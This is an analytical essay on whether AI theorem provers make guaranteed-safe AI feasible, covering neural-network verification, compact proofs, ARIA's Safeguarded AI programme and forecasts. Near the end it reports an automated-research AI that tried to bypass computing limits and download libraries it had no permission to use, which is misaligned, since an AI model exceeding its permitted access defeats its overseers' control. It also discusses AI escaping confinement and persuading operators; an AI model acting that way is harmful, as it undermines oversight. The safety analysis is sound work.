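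Dickson's last objection is that it's hard to confirm that a proof applies to a particular machine. Dozens of people could recompile the Riemann proof, but the buyer of a synthesizer can't tell from a proof whether the device was built to the verified design, and the user of a chatbot can't tell which system is running on a distant server. Omohundro proposes hardware that detects tampering and erases its keys, along with trustworthy records of how each part was made. These safeguards also depend on physical devices, so their guarantees need world models of their own. Progress in theorem proving has done little to address this objection.

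### What neural-network verifiers prove

A neural network is a precise mathematical object, so a proof about its outputs needs no model of the outside world. Researchers compare tools for finding such proofs in an annual competition, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Each task consists of a network, a set of inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. The tool must either prove that the condition holds for every input in the set or produce an input that violates it.

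A common condition is local robustness. For an image x₀ that the network classifies correctly, the region around x₀ contains every image made by changing each of its pixel values by at most ε. The network is robust at x₀ if it gives the same label to every image in this region. For small colour images, with ε equal to one step of a 256-step brightness scale, the region contains about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ images. No test could cover them all, but they look practically the same as the original. A proof of robustness at x₀ doesn't apply to a new photograph of the same object. In one set of tasks for indoor robots, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

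These are some of the tasks in the 2025 and 2026 competitions:

| Task set | Parameters per network | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | A safe region contains only permitted states, and the controlled system never leaves it |
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's numerical code gets the same label |
| ACAS Xu aircraft advice | 13,000 | Advice on turning follows set rules over ranges of flight conditions |
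| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Local robustness |
| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Local robustness |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Robustness to changes in anything from one pixel to the whole image |

VGG-16 is the largest network in the table, but it is listed because the organisers set the task, which does not mean that a verifier solved it. The prover Goedel-Prover-V2, with 32 billion parameters, is more than 200 times larger than VGG-16. The table includes only small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Their designers cut them to two or three layers and replaced a standard component to make verification manageable, and the resulting networks classify only about 60% of test images correctly.

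The sentence filters come closest to a language model. In these filters, a language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network uses those numbers to decide, for example, whether the user is asking if the chatbot is human. Verification covers only the small network. The box around each sentence comes from a set of automatically generated rewordings, so other rewordings may fall outside it.

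The tasks on controllers are closer to what guaranteed-safe AI requires. One set concerns the stability of a neural controller for a drone in two dimensions. These tasks do not answer Dickson, because the drone is itself modeled by a small neural network trained to approximate its motion. In another set, an image generator replaces the runway camera on a taxiing aircraft. Proofs in either set hold relative to a learned world model, and a separate argument would have to bound d.

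### Why exact verification is hard

Many of these networks use ReLU neurons, which output max(0, z) for an input z. Each neuron is either off, with output 0, or on, with output z. Once someone fixes which neurons are on, the network becomes linear, and standard methods can quickly find any violation. The difficulty is the number of on/off combinations, which is up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, even for an ACAS Xu network with only 300 neurons.

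Deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete. A violation is quick to check once the input is known, but a fast method that found a violating input whenever one exists would also solve a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. One of these problems is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, with clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". Kaulen and colleagues include a task set that encodes 3-SAT as a ReLU network.

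Write 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause above, a single neuron can compute:

max(0, x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

The neuron for each clause is 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. Two more neurons for each variable compute max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1). This is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so it detects values that are neither true nor false. The second output adds up these terms. Some input gives a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0 exactly when the clauses can all be true together. A verifier that was always fast would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

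This limits what a better prover can do. A single violating input proves that a network violates a property, but most computer scientists expect that for some networks even the shortest proof that no violation exists is enormous. Guaranteed-safe AI relies on proofs that are hard to find but easy to check, and no prover could find such a proof for these networks. NP-completeness describes the worst case, however. Trained networks may be easier to verify, and developers can train them to be easier still.

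In practice, verifiers calculate bounds on each neuron's output instead of trying every combination. Simple bounds are often too loose. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but bounding the two terms separately gives a range of −2 to 2. The winner in both years, α,β-CROWN, tracks how each bound depends on the input, which avoids much of this looseness. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits the problem into cases, such as one where a neuron is on and one where it is off. On the main 2025 tasks, it proved 1,493 properties and found 1,082 violations.

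AI is also speeding up the construction of verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that second place went to vibecheck, a verifier that researchers at Stony Brook University created with Claude Code in two months. More labour of this kind should let people verify a wider range of networks, but it doesn't remove the exponential growth in the worst case.

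These tools' answers are also weaker evidence than a Lean proof. The competition doesn't require proofs that can be independently checked, although the organisers hope to require them eventually. Many of the methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In 2025 the organisers found inputs that violated a condition on one machine but not on another. When they rescored the results with a tolerance of one in a million, wrong or unsupported answers rose from 5 to 17 for the verifier NeuralSAT and from 2 to 20 for CORA. α,β-CROWN had none under either rule. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues standardised the software that decides such cases, which makes the verdicts repeatable but doesn't establish whether a condition holds very close to its boundary. Verifiers can account for rounding, as PyRAT does on ordinary processors.

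### Compact proofs

Knowing how a network works can shorten a proof about it. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal calculations behind a network's answers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs, a method for turning an explanation of those calculations into a guarantee. Researchers write a program that takes the network's weights and the explanation and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy over a given distribution of inputs. If the explanation is poor, the bound is still true but too low to be useful.

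The prototype in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) used one-layer transformers that pick out the largest of K numbers. For example, with four numbers between 0 and 63, a brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million possible lists and gives its exact accuracy. Suppose instead that the network works by attending mainly to the largest number and copying whatever it attends to. A proof can then check that attention favours the larger number in each of the 4,096 pairs, check the copying for each of the 64 numbers, and bound the effect of everything else. With ten numbers, the brute-force proof would need about 10¹⁸ runs, but the number of pairs would stay the same.

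The shorter proof usually gives a looser bound, because it must allow for the worst case in whatever the explanation leaves out. In the prototype, the researchers compared proofs that relied on different amounts of understanding and found preliminary evidence that more understanding reduces the computation a proof needs, and that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds. They could not do much to shorten the part of the proof about copying.

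The main obstacle was what the researchers call compounding structureless errors. A trained network deviates in many small ways from any simple explanation of how it works. If there are 100 deviations, each shifting the result by up to 0.01, a worst-case proof must allow for a total shift of 1, even though random deviations would mostly cancel and leave about 0.1. In deeper networks, these errors compound from layer to layer. The researchers suggest settling for guarantees about the typical case, but that would be risky for a network whose goals are in doubt, because its deviations might not be random.

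Compact proofs are still far from a safety guarantee. The prototype networks lack components that ordinary language models have, and they perform only a toy task. A bound on average accuracy is unsuitable for a deceptive system, because a proof of 99.9% accuracy allows failure on one input in a thousand, and those could be the inputs that matter. AI systems may well take over explaining networks and writing these proofs, but a better prover can't remove the small deviations.

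### Proving properties of the output

Developers can also leave the network unverified and prove something about what it produces, as with lean-zip. In his short talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark goes further and proposes not deploying the most powerful networks at all. The networks would discover new algorithms and then write them as conventional code with proofs. Tegmark says that if Yoshua Bengio invented a better way to fly to the space station, people would ask him to write the program and then verify it, rather than put him in charge of steering the rocket.

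This works only for knowledge that someone can write down as code. Tegmark observes that cats can write down none of what they know and people only a modest part, and he conjectures that the share grows with intelligence. Nobody has tested that conjecture on systems more capable than today's. Rocket guidance is a favourable example because the specification comes from physics, and the successes in vericoding also began with a specification. No formal rule defines what counts as a pedestrian in a photograph, so a program that recognises them would probably contain another trained network.

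How much harm a proof can prevent depends on what the AI system produces:

| Output | What a proof could rule out | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Wrong results, crashes, access beyond its permissions | Harmful use of a correct program, faults in layers beneath the proof |
| Engineering design | Breaches of formal design rules | Gaps in the rules, bad materials or construction |
| Order for DNA | Synthesis of a sequence without approval | A dangerous sequence that reviewers approve by mistake |
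| Plan of action | Steps or spending beyond fixed limits | Harm that depends on how other people react |
| Conversation | Little beyond format and length | Manipulation, false claims, dangerous advice |

The approach is strongest against attacks on software. A verified program resists both an attacker's AI and the developer's own, and no one needs to know the attacker's goals. Omohundro stressed this use most in 2024, and Tegmark says his group is working on verifying the messaging app Signal.

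The approach is weakest where harm arises outside what has been verified. One participant in the 2024 discussion imagined a program that sends only ordinary queries to a database on the internet, but in an order that triggers an unknown bug. Proving the program harmless would require a model of every system it might contact. The approach also assumes that nothing leaves the AI system without a proof. A system that talks to its operators might persuade them to make an exception, and one that obtained its own hardware would be outside the scheme. Omohundro agreed that hidden AI systems could be a huge problem.

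### Bounding harm when the right model is unknown

Some actions have no exact safety rule, but a separate program could still estimate the probability of harm and block an action if the estimate is too high. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this as a form of guarantee when no proof is available, if the estimate converges on a true upper bound as computation increases. Bengio and his coauthors have developed a Bayesian version that weights many theories of how the world works, rather than choosing one in advance, and updates the weights as data arrive.

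A bound of this type can be derived as follows. Let w be the true theory's starting weight, and choose a small probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of the true theory never falls below δ·w, however much data arrives. For it to fall that far, the weighted average of all the theories would have to predict the data at least 1/δ times better than the true theory does. When the true theory generates the data, the chance that this ever happens is at most δ. So the program keeps every theory τ whose weight is at least δ·w and uses the most pessimistic of them:

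P_real(harm) ≤ max over the kept theories of P_τ(harm)

This holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. If δ is 1% and w is one in a million, the program must keep every theory with a weight of at least one in 100 million. It blocks any action that is disastrous under even one of the theories it keeps.

The derivation assumes that the true theory is on the list. If the best theory is only an approximation, the derivation must again account for its distance from reality, d. The developers must also know a lower limit for w, which is hard to justify for a theory that nobody has identified. They need a definition of harm that applies under each theory, and they must calculate the weights correctly, which is infeasible for a rich set of theories. A neural network could approximate the calculation, but then the guarantee would again depend on an unverified network. A prover can check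 the derivation and the surrounding code, but it can't supply these assumptions.

More data can rule out an overly pessimistic theory only if its predictions differ from those of other theories about something people can observe. Two theories might agree about every laboratory test of a DNA sequence but disagree about whether it would start an epidemic. Nobody can release the sequence to find out, so the program would keep blocking it even if it were harmless. Developers could make the program useful again by dropping the pessimistic theory, but the bound would then hold only if they were right to drop it.

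## Forecasts and funding decisions by advocates and critics

Nobody has built a general-purpose AI system with a safety guarantee, so some of the evidence on feasibility comes from informed people's predictions and funders' decisions. This is weaker evidence than an experiment. Forecasters may have unpublished knowledge or may just be enthusiastic, and funders can drop a project for reasons unrelated to whether it would have worked. But enough time has passed to check several forecasts, and a large British research programme built on these ideas has changed course.

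### Forecasts and what happened

In a 2023 paper, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that provably safe systems were the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They expected AI to make such systems feasible soon by automating formal verification and interpretability research. Omohundro was more specific in the 2024 debate with Andrew Dickson, where he reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. He believed this would lead to a surge of applications, including ones for safety.

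One of Omohundro's critics in that debate thought current techniques would make it practical to prove that a program meets its specification, though they had not done so yet. Proving that the program could never harm some other system seemed to him entirely out of reach.

In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Kleppmann forecast in December 2025 that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He argued that developers rationally skip proofs for most software because the expected cost of bugs is lower than the cost of proving their absence. AI makes proofs cheaper and more useful, he argued, because people would rather not review large amounts of machine-written code. He expected proof writing to be fully automated within a few years. The hard part would then be writing the right specification, which he considers far easier than writing a proof by hand.

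In 2026 the formal-verification company Galois argued in *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* that provers able to settle Erdős problems can also automate the hardest part of verifying software, and that proving a system correct becomes "the last patch you need".

| Forecast | Part about proving | Part about applications |
|---|---|---|
| Omohundro, 2024 | PhD level by 2026: came true | A flood of safety applications: so far mostly software |
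| His critic, 2024 | Full proofs of a program's own behaviour within reach: true for some small programs | Proofs that it harms nothing else out of reach: still true |
| Dickson, 2024 | | No strong guarantees against the major AI threats in the near term: true so far |
| Kleppmann, 2025 | Full automation within a few years: already true for some small projects | Mainstream use in the foreseeable future: undecided |
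| Galois, 2026 | Proofs cheap enough to use widely: true for small programs, undecided for large ones | An end to constant patching: not so far |

"PhD level" has no agreed test, but provers that solve most problems from PhD qualifying exams and can formalize Fermat's Last Theorem pass any reasonable one. The forecasts about proving have therefore largely come true, some of them early. The forecasts about applications have done so only for software. No one has produced the verified DNA synthesizer that Dickson and Omohundro argued about, or an AI system with a proven limit on the harm it can do.

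This doesn't refute Omohundro, who set no deadline for the applications and mainly wanted to protect software, hardware and cryptography from AI attackers. The strongest provers are also only months old. The pessimists deserve limited credit for having been right for two years, because something this difficult was unlikely to happen that quickly, and their forecast covers only "the near term".

Kleppmann's forecast has a weakness that he partly acknowledges, which is that users, rather than developers, often bear the cost of bugs. A developer who doesn't pay for failures has little reason to buy even a cheap proof, so falling prices may not be enough to make verification mainstream. He expects culture to become the limiting factor, but liability rules might matter as much. Galois's claim about the last patch is too strong, because the lean-zip library had a proof and still needed a repair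 in a part the theorem didn't cover.

### ARIA's gatekeeper

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that funds ambitious, high-risk research. It budgeted £59 million for Safeguarded AI, its programme on guaranteed-safe AI. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, set out the original plan in *Safeguarded AI* (2024). Yoshua Bengio joined as scientific director in August 2024 (ARIA, 2024).

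The plan centred on a "gatekeeper", which would let an autonomous AI system operate only with a proof of safety. AI models of roughly human ability would help experts write a safety specification and a mathematical model of, for example, an electricity grid. People would review every change. Other AI models would train a controller that was easy to verify, and search for a proof that the chance of an unsafe outcome stayed below a set limit under every starting condition the mathematical model allowed. Operators would deploy the controller only if a verified checker accepted the proof.

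In one example specification, the chance that anyone suffers harm they would have avoided if the AI had done nothing must be below one in 10,000. Unlike a limit on total harm, this rule doesn't let the system make up for injuring one person by protecting many others.

One design would need proofs while the system was running. Before each action, a verifier would have to show that a backup controller could return the system to a safe state afterwards. If the verifier failed or ran out of time, the backup would take over, relying on the previous step's proof that it could recover. A faster prover would directly help this design by reducing interruptions.

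Dalrymple wanted to show, by the end of the programme, a gatekeeper outperforming existing operations in at least one narrow field where full use would be worth billions of pounds. He looked for fields where scientists already agreed on how things work and where small measurement errors would not ruin the predictions. These criteria were sensible for a first demonstration but avoided the hardest part of building a world model, so a success with electricity grids would have been only weak evidence about biology or human behaviour.

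His larger hope was that if AI developers and governments came to believe in the approach, they might agree to use superhuman AI only inside such systems until the world had adequate defences against rogue AI. Using a simplified game-theoretic model, he estimated that they could keep such an agreement if it had to last less than 15 years and the restricted systems delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI.

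### How the programme changed

ARIA has since changed all three parts of the plan:

| Part of the 2024 plan | Original aim | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Shared languages for world models, specifications and proofs, with a checker and tools for experts | Renamed Tooling and extended to software, hardware and systems of many AI agents |
| Machine learning | AI that helps to write world models, searches for proofs and trains verifiable controllers | Cancelled in November 2025, with its £18 million moved to Tooling |
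| Applications | Gatekeepers in real use, for example in energy or clinical trials | Planned second phase dropped in early 2026, with new funding for cybersecurity instead |

In June 2025, ARIA opened a call for a single team to lead the machine-learning part of the programme, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025). It stopped the selection five months later, shortly before applications closed, and ended that part of the programme. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general-purpose AI would soon supply many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop, and that ARIA would more likely than not have rejected all the applicants.

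On its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA gave a different reason for dropping the second phase of applications. It had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service, but this depended on the possibility that developers would not make AI with dangerous uses openly available. ARIA concluded that faster progress had ruled that possibility out. It let the existing projects finish.

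Nora Ammann took over as director in spring 2026, and Dalrymple became an adviser. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents the handover as routine, because directors normally serve three years, so it isn't evidence that the original plan had failed. In her revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She now aims to make society more resilient to AI in general.

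ARIA's decisions are weak evidence about whether gatekeepers are technically feasible, because none of these reasons is that someone built a gatekeeper and it didn't work. One of the early application teams, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses. ARIA presents this work as a highlight, but the team was preparing for a gatekeeper rather than testing one. ARIA's decisions are better evidence about timing, since even the programme's sponsor came to doubt that gatekeepers could win agreement soon enough.

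### Whether faster provers were a reason

ARIA did not name theorem provers among its reasons for cancelling the machine-learning work. In the November 2025 interview, ARIA illustrated the rapid progress with the research organisation METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI can complete. Ammann's thesis lists papers on AlphaProof and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 as further reading but does not discuss their results.

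Provers were still indirectly part of the reason. The cancelled work included training AI to search for proofs about physical systems under AI control, an ability the programme needed. General models have since succeeded in loops such as h1, which supports Dalrymple's decision, at least for mathematics and short programs. An £18 million specialist prover would probably have become outdated quickly.

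The cybersecurity programme explicitly relies on cheaper proof search. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from May, argues that AI excels at the search that made verification so expensive. It cites the 2025 vericoding results, but uses scores pooled across models, which no single model reached. By the time of the call, newer models with better harnesses were doing much better, which supports ARIA's conclusion more strongly than the results it cited.

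Faster provers influenced the next funding decisions, but they did not bring guaranteed-safe AI in its original form closer to a demonstration.

### The cybersecurity bet

The call offers £20 million for three to six "blue teams", which build security software with machine-checked proofs, and an independent "red team", which tries to break it. In each eight-week cycle, the blue teams build and verify for six weeks, the red team attacks for one, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing a new target. Short cycles let the teams attempt larger systems as AI improves.

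ARIA expects each blue team of two to four people to spend up to £200,000 on computation per cycle. Over the 15 months from September 2026 to November 2027, this could come to £1.6 million, or about half of a typical grant. Experts used to do almost all the work of verification themselves, so this budget is a sign of how much ARIA thinks AI has changed it.

The argument for using proofs in cybersecurity is that a program receives only bits, so its possible behaviour is bounded. On this view, if developers specify which behaviour is acceptable and prove that the program stays within it, attackers have no flaw to exploit. ARIA applies this argument only to "pure cyber", which excludes deceived employees, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical leaks from hardware. It estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so complete success would still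 leave more than half of the total cost. ARIA also accepts that a specification may be incomplete or an assumption false, so it wants a red team.

One precedent is the HACMS programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, in which verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, one of them a helicopter with people on board. This shows that verification can work on carefully chosen components, but not that AI can extend it to ordinary software at an acceptable cost, which is the hypothesis ARIA wants to test.

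A newer version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* still did not name the successful teams. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gave 31 October 2026 as the next deadline for blue teams.

Ammann accepts that an ordinary proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach, and proposes that AI search for a certificate instead. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until the system settles, as the energy of a pendulum with friction does. A checker then only has to confirm that the quantity falls from every state, without following the system's whole future. But when the certificate is itself a neural network, confirming this requires verifying that network, with the same difficulties of scale.

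Ammann also leaves open whether the leading AI models will remain steerable through 2030. A proof checker removes the need to trust whoever wrote a proof, but her programme also relies on AI to help write world models and specifications. If those AI models became unreliable or deceptive, easily produced proofs would not make up for losing reliable help with that work.

### Researchers who changed their minds

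In January 2026, Dalrymple also cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if nobody makes further progress on alignment, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. His reason, which was unrelated to proofs, was that the most efficient way for a model to become capable now seemed to him to involve learning nearly all human concepts, including what it means to be good. He thought this made alignment much easier than he had expected.

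Others are less reassured. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that the work is still "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Stuart Russell, who helped launch the guaranteed-safe AI agenda with Dalrymple, believes that safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. Dalrymple's new estimate is a judgement about how much the world needs guarantees, and doesn't address whether anyone can provide them.

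The newsletter *Progress in GSAI* (short for guaranteed-safe AI) changed its name at the end of 2025 to *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* Its author still liked the 2024 position paper but found the agenda too much like science fiction, and saw more value in straightforward work that others were neglecting. He also disliked the word "guarantee" because he sees formal verification as one imperfect layer of defence among several.

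He gives his technical reasons in *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*. He regards the compact-proofs experiment as roughly a negative result. Even for a toy task, the computation needed for a proof grew almost with the cube of the network's width, so a network a hundred times wider could need close to a million times as much. He calls proving things about the network itself a "nonstarter". He would rather harden the software that society depends on, and confine AI systems so that they can affect the world only through code they have proved correct.

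Faster provers changed his mind about confinement, the idea of keeping a powerful AI in a box. Many safety researchers used to dismiss it, and he still expects a sufficiently advanced AI to escape, for example through physical signals that the proof ignores. But he is betting that AI will become extremely good at writing proofs before it becomes that dangerous, which would leave a period when the box is useful. Omohundro disagrees with the retreat to layered defence, and told the author that he would rather try to close the gap between the specification and the world.

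### Who gains from being believed

Many of these sources have something to gain. Galois promotes its own verification tools in the article that predicts their success. *Can we secure AI with formal methods?* (2026), an issue of the renamed newsletter, describes 2026 as the year investors pressed AI mathematics companies to move into writing verified software. Announcements from those companies may therefore reflect what investors want to hear as well as what the technology can do.

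ARIA has to justify its spending, and its chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, led HACMS, the project ARIA cites as its main precedent. She knows the evidence unusually well but is not a neutral judge of it. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that the head of a parliamentary committee had called Clifford's two roles a clear conflict of interest. That doesn't show that Anthropic influenced Safeguarded AI, but leading AI companies stand to benefit from the programme because ARIA expects them to use its tools to train their models.

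ARIA cites Kleppmann's prediction to support its claim that AI is changing the cost of verification. Counting the prediction and ARIA's funding decision as separate signs of progress would therefore count some of the same evidence twice.

Critics have interests too. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* works on Hypothesis, a popular tool for software testing, and testing is the main alternative to proving software correct. He argues that there are substantial gaps between the properties people want, the specification, the program and reality. Anyone can check that argument without trusting him, and the faults in lean-zip support it.

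Dalrymple gave up an £18 million part of his own programme, and the newsletter's author dismissed a line of research that his readers might have hoped to see succeed. These judgements are more convincing because they went against each man's interest. But both then turned towards cybersecurity, where results come sooner and customers already exist. Their choices show where they expect progress within a few years, but not that the harder goal is impossible. If ARIA publishes the red team's reports, they should be more informative than these opinions because they will record which verified systems the attackers broke and how.

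## Which levels of alignment difficulty cheaper proofs help with, and by when

The success of AI provers should make anyone think guaranteed-safe AI is more likely to be feasible. We can narrow down how much more likely with simple arithmetic, starting with the share of the work behind a guarantee that is proof.

### How much of the cost is proof

Suppose proof accounts for 90% of the cost of a verified system and AI makes it 100 times cheaper. The other 10% stays the same and the proof falls to 0.9% of the old total, so the whole job costs about 11% of what it did. If proof accounts for only 30% of the cost, the same advance leaves the total at about 70%. In general, if proof has a share s of the cost and becomes k times cheaper, the new cost is this fraction of the old one:

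(1 − s) + s/k

Even free proofs can't bring the cost below 1 − s.

Proofs make up about 90% of the human labour for some verified software. Theorem Labs estimates that they would have made up 91% of the human labour in its translation of a textbook from Rocq into Lean. The share is probably lower for a new program, because it has no original to serve as its specification.

Nobody has produced a guarantee for an AI system that acts in the world, so nobody has measured proof's share of the cost. ARIA's first budget for its Safeguarded AI programme allotted 31% to machine learning, which covered more than proof search. That makes an estimate of 30% for proof alone look high, though a research budget is only a rough guide to the cost of a finished guarantee.

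Once proofs are a hundred times cheaper, further progress in provers hardly lowers the total cost. Another hundredfold fall in price would take the software example from 10.9% to 10.0% and the other example from 70.3% to 70.0%. Trust shifts in the same direction as cost. Ammann expects that, as proof scales up, what people have to trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

Reuse makes the picture more hopeful. Dalrymple and colleagues argued that developers could spread the cost of a good specification over many AI systems, whereas they have to pay for a thorough set of tests again with each new one. Suppose the first guarantee costs 100 units, 30 of them for proof, and the developers then release nine more versions:

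| Case | Old cost | Cost with proofs 100 times cheaper | Remaining share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version | 100 | 70.3 | 70% |
| Ten versions, same specification and world model throughout | 370 | 73 | 20% |
| Ten versions, half of that work repeated for each new one | 685 | 388 | 57% |

The middle row fits a compression library, whose file format stays the same for decades, while the last row is closer to an AI system whose surroundings change with each release.

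Cheap proofs may also make specifications cheaper to write, because engineers can test a draft and immediately see what it permits. If this halved the other 70 units of cost, a single version would cost 35% of the old total instead of 70%. This saving is a guess, but h1's disproofs of faulty conjectures show how it might happen.

All these cost estimates assume that money can buy every part of the guarantee. At present, it can't buy a sound model of how people will respond to a persuasive AI system. For parts like that, it makes more sense to ask how likely we are to get them at all than how much they would cost.

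### What the provers do to the odds

Someone in 2024 might have given a probability of 0.3 that AI would make the necessary proofs practical, 0.3 that people could write an adequate specification, and 0.2 that they could build an adequate world model. If a guarantee needs all three and they are independent, its probability is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 1.8%. Raising the probability for proofs to 0.95 roughly triples the total, but only to 5.7%.

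The total can rise by at most a factor of 3.3 here, which is one divided by the original probability for proof. Someone who already expected provers to succeed, as Omohundro did, should therefore change their mind least. For someone whose original probability was 0.9, certainty about proof would raise the total by only a ninth.

For verified software, the same improvement in proof raises the total by the same ratio but by many more percentage points. If the chances of an adequate specification and an adequate world model are both 0.9, the total rises from 24% to 77%, a gain of 53 percentage points, compared with 4 in the first example. The same theorem-proving results can therefore reasonably look decisive to someone who wants a secure file server and marginal to someone who wants a limit on the harm an AI agent can do.

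Even the 0.95 is reasonable only for the kinds of statements that AI has already proved. It would be too high for a guarantee that needs a theorem about the internals of a large neural network, because such a theorem may not have a short proof.

The three parts are connected, since a model that writes proofs can also draft specifications and world models. Suppose the chance of a good specification is 0.5 if provers succeed, and the chance of a good world model is 0.3 if both of the other parts succeed. After the advance in proof, the chance that all three succeed is then about 14%. But the connection also raises the estimate from before the advance, from 1.8% to 4.5%, so the advance still makes guaranteed-safe AI only about three times as likely.

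Justifying a larger gain requires separate evidence about the other parts. One piece of evidence is that the provers that performed best were general-purpose models. If only a specialist like AlphaProof had succeeded, that would have suggested little about modelling an epidemic or defining harm. But most of Leanstral's alarms about real code were false, so being good at proofs doesn't make a model equally good at working out what people intended.

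The same progress also brings dangerous systems sooner, and the guarantee must exist before people need it. Suppose faster AI has cut the chance of being in time from 0.5 to 0.2. In the first example, the probability of a guarantee that arrives in time then rises only from 0.9% to 1.1%, so nearly all of the gain disappears. If the chance of being in time falls by more than about 68%, guaranteed-safe AI becomes less likely to help than before, even though every technical part is at least as feasible as it was.

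### How much time the unsolved parts have

METR measures the length of software task that an AI system can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put that length at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. It had doubled about every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019. A working year of 2,000 hours is between eight and nine doublings away, so AI would reach that length in early 2028 on the faster trend and in the second half of 2030 on the slower one. METR later lowered its recent values by up to a fifth, which would delay these dates by only a month or two.

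An AI system that can do a year of software work isn't necessarily dangerous, and either trend could flatten and leave decades to spare. The essay *prediction on mathematics and ai* gives a reason to expect much less time. It argues that superhuman AI mathematicians would quickly find better architectures and training methods, and that "superhuman everything" would follow soon afterwards. They would still need some experiments, but each would be more informative than most that people run today. Nobody knows how much of AI research is held up by ideas and how much by chips and training time. The argument is weaker if chips and training time matter more, because a new theorem doesn't make a training run finish sooner.

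*Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, a January 2025 forum post by an undergraduate, predicted near-superhuman Lean provers within months. The hope was that people could then, for a while, put almost any well-posed mathematical question to systems that were still poor at long-term planning, and so get the theory of alignment from AI that was not yet dangerous. One reply suggested that this period could last several years.

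The provers arrived later than expected in the post, and their skill at proof came with other abilities. General-purpose models now write the proofs, and the Claude agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem sustained a large project for eleven days. They predicted their own progress badly, so their planning was far from superhuman. Even so, the period in which AI can prove nearly anything but can't carry out a long plan looks shorter than hoped for in the post, and it may already be ending.

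What the unsolved parts need is mostly not computation:

| Part of the guarantee | What sets its pace | How much faster AI would help |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | Computation | Almost entirely |
| Formal definitions of familiar concepts | Writing and human review | A lot with the writing, less with the review |
| A theory of how the system's surroundings behave | Scientific understanding | Perhaps a lot in physics, less for human behaviour |
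| Evidence that the world model is accurate | Experiments and time in operation | Little |
| Agreement on acceptable risk | Discussion among the people affected | Little |

Time in operation is the hardest of these to shorten. To be 95% confident that a machine causes a serious accident less than once in 1,000 years of use, engineers need about 3,000 machine-years without one. A thousand machines would take three years to accumulate that record, which is longer than AI would take to reach year-long tasks if METR's faster trend holds. The machines would run without the guarantee during those three years, and a major redesign would restart the count.

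Ammann's plan for the ARIA programme fits this ordering. Cybersecurity comes first, then concurrent software and hardware, then systems such as energy grids and medical devices. The programme ends in late 2027, and she expects others to build the most consequential applications after that. On the faster trend, AI would be able to do year-long tasks within months of the programme's end. Verified software, secure containment and perhaps controllers for a few well-understood machines could be ready by then, but a world model that covers human behaviour almost certainly would not be.

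### Easy worlds: protection from people and from carelessness

Whether such partial results are enough depends on how hard alignment is. In easy worlds, levels 1 to 3 of Sammy Martin's scale, training with human or AI feedback is enough to align even very powerful systems, so proofs about what an AI system will do are mostly a backup. But *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* points out that the easier alignment is, the more of the remaining danger comes from misuse. Easily produced proofs help directly with misuse by removing flaws that a person with a capable AI could exploit.

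For example, in a 2025 interview with ARIA, Dalrymple proposed a formally verified firewall to protect the connections used by power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which once sent their signals over dedicated wires and now often use the internet. The specification defines which messages may pass, and writing it doesn't require a theory of human values.

Carelessness is the other danger in easy worlds, and *How difficult is AI alignment* describes a real case. An AI system for automated research tried to bypass limits on its computing time and download software libraries it had no permission to use, because its objective rewarded only completed research. A limit on computing time is easy to state formally, and a proof that the surrounding software enforces it would hold however the system behaved, but the proof would not fix the objective. If a company trains a system to raise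 reported satisfaction, a valid proof that reported satisfaction will rise does not protect customers whom the system deceives.

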